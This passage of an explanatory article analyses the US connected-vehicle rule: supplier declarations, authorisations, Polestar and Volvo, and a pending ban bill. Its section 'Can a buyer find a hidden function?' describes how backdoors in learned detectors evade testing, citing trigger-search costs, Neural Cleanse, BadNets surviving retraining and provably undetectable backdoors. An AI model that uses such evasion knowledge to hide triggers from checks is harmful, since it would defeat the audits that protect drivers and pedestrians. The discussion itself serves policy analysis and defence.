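| Driver-assistance and battery-management systems as such | No | |

The rule therefore covers a learned pedestrian detector in an automated driving system, but not the same network in a car that only assists its driver. It also would not cover the battery system that Yutong could access, although the modem that provided the access is the kind of hardware the rule covers.

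Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control face a stricter ban. From model year 2027, they may not sell cars with any of the covered hardware or software, even if all of it comes from outside China and Russia. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, they also may not offer commercial services with automated cars, and the department expects these services to include robotaxis.

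The rule applies only to road vehicles under 10,001 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. It doesn't cover trains, city buses or most lorries, so it would not have kept the Yutong buses off the road. According to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, the department intended to propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

### Declarations instead of tests

A manufacturer must file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before selling or importing the first cars of a model year with covered software. In it, the manufacturer certifies that no supplier with the prohibited links designed, developed, made or supplied the software. The manufacturer must have checked its supply chain and must keep documents that identify the author, date, component and supplier of every proprietary addition. Importers of covered hardware file a similar declaration.

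These requirements don't include attacking the software as a test or searching it for hidden functions. An update alone requires a new declaration only if it makes the earlier one misleading about where the software came from. The documents for a learned detector could be complete without showing who labelled its training pictures.

The rule exempts parts imported to repair cars from before model year 2030. General authorisations also permit some uses without individual approval. The proposed rule listed them for producers of fewer than 1,000 vehicles, cars used for testing or display, and cars on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year. The department now issues these authorisations separately from the rule and has amended them twice.

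Other companies can apply for a specific authorisation. They must explain how they would limit Chinese or Russian government influence. They can also submit a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 and propose controls such as software validation. A company's security measures therefore matter mainly when it asks for an exception.

### Polestar out, Volvo in

The software ban already affects cars on sale, because carmakers usually launch a model year during the previous calendar year. Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by China's Geely, did not get authorisation and must stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Volvo, also part of Geely, may continue under certain conditions, according to ClubAlfa's *Polestar faces US sales ban because of Chinese software*.

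Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) infers that the government looks at how each brand develops and manages its software rather than at who owns the brand. That may explain the different outcomes, but Chinese control alone triggers the ban, so Volvo also needed permission. Neither report gives the conditions attached to Volvo's permission, so it is hard to judge whether they reduce the risk.

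The rule affects American companies too. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus.

In June 2026 the department began letting suppliers apply for approval of a particular product. Once it is approved, any eligible carmaker can use it without a specific authorisation of its own. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating A “Trusted Supplier” Program* says that suppliers must describe their controls and that the department may demand further safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorizations* invites applications but does not yet list any approved suppliers.

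Congress may extend the restrictions. In early December 2026, four lawmakers from both parties agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. It would ban the import, manufacture and sale of vehicles primarily designed or made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from 1 January 2027, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban China-linked vehicles from 2027*. The ban would also cover resale, according to *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026). Both chambers still have to pass the bill. Until it becomes law, the 2025 rule and its original dates apply.

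Under a Senate defence bill, cars that the existing rule prohibits would not be allowed on US military sites from July 2027 (*Mondaq's Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*).

### Can a buyer find a hidden function?

The strongest argument for excluding suppliers is that buyers can't check what they are buying. A large learned model might contain a backdoor that no test reveals, and the supplier could add one later through an update. The buyer then has to trust the supplier, so it matters who can give the supplier orders. The Commerce Department's reasons for the rule don't depend on machine learning, but learned models make this argument stronger.

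Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Suppose the trigger is a square of 4 × 4 pixels, each black or white, placed anywhere in a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels. There are 65,536 patterns and 48,841 positions, or about 3.2 billion combinations for a single image. A computer that took 5 milliseconds to test each combination would need about 185 days. If each pixel could be one of eight shades of grey instead of just black or white, it would need about two billion years.

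Better methods work backwards from the model to find possible triggers. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) calculates, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any image. If most labels of a sign classifier need a patch of about 100 pixels and one needs only 15, that label probably has a backdoor. This works well against small stickers, but a large trigger is harder to find because its label no longer stands out. The method also needs adapting for a backdoor that makes a detector miss a person, since the detector then gives no label.

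Retraining the model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put one into a network that recognized US road signs, then retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

Detection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only query the model can't find even one input for which its output differs from the clean version's. The paper also shows that, in some simple kinds of network, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who can inspect every parameter.

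These proofs don't show that a printed pattern beside a road can trigger an undetectable backdoor. A signature depends on exact digital values, and a camera filming a poster would probably change some of them. A backdoor that works in rain and from several angles and distances has to respond to many different images, so a search is more likely to find one of them. An attacker who can insert exact values into the image stream avoids these problems, which is another reason to authenticate the camera's images.

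The claim that no test can exclude a backdoor is therefore correct for large models, but tests can make one less likely. Let b be the chance that a model has a backdoor and d the chance that a scan finds it. If the scan finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the remaining risk is:

Risk after a clean scan = b × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − b × d)

The table uses invented values of 2% for a distrusted supplier and 0.1% for a trusted one.

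| Supplier | No scan | Scan finds half of backdoors | Scan finds 99% of backdoors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrusted | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Trusted | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The distrusted supplier's model is ten times as risky as an unscanned model from the trusted supplier after the weak scan, but only about a fifth as risky after the strong scan. For large detectors, the weak scan seems closer to what buyers can do today, especially if the supplier knows the method and designs the backdoor to escape it. Choosing the supplier carefully is therefore reasonable. But nobody can measure the 2% and the 0.1%, and a government that excludes a whole country is making a political judgement about those figures.

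Like an audit, a scan covers only one version of the model. A buyer could refuse updates until it has scanned them, but would then run software with known weaknesses for longer.

### Hackers, home-grown sabotage and trade

A supplier's country is weak evidence of how well its products withstand attacks by outsiders. The experts involved in Ruter's test found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. Somebody with no connection to Yutong or the Chinese government might have exploited them before the platform's provider fixed them. A European update server could have similar flaws. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* similarly attributes the risk to the new technology rather than to the product's origin.

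Attackers can also reach customers through a trusted supplier. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in signed updates from SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. A carmaker that bought only American software could be attacked in the same way, and its declaration of conformity would still be accurate.

The Commerce Department cites malware that China has placed in American infrastructure networks. The malware is good evidence of hostile intent, which supports the rule. But as far as is publicly known, the attackers hacked into those networks rather than selling equipment to them, so excluding Chinese suppliers would not have kept them out.

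A manufacturer may also have a commercial motive to disable its own vehicles. Trains from the Polish maker Newag stopped working after visits to a competitor's workshop, according to Money.bg, and Polish hackers found undocumented remote access and functions that could simulate faults. Newag has denied sabotaging its trains. An independent examination of the software exposed the problem in trains that a rule based on Chinese or Russian origin would not have covered.

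These objections show that excluding suppliers isn't enough, but the rule does remove the easier way to tamper with updates for the products it covers. A government that controls a supplier can order it to change an update, whereas a hacker first has to break into the supplier.

Trade interests clearly play a part in the new bill. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars a national security threat because of the data they collect, but also promises to "level the playing field for American workers". Representative Debbie Dingell talks mainly about subsidies, unfair trade practices and jobs. Several unions and an association of car suppliers support the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs*.

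A trade motive is a reason to examine which products a ban covers, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong. The 2025 rule concentrates on modems and automated driving software, which fits its stated purpose fairly well, but it leaves out buses, and a bus carries far more people than a car. A ban on every car built in China is harder to justify on security grounds alone, because it would include cars whose communication and driving software comes entirely from elsewhere.
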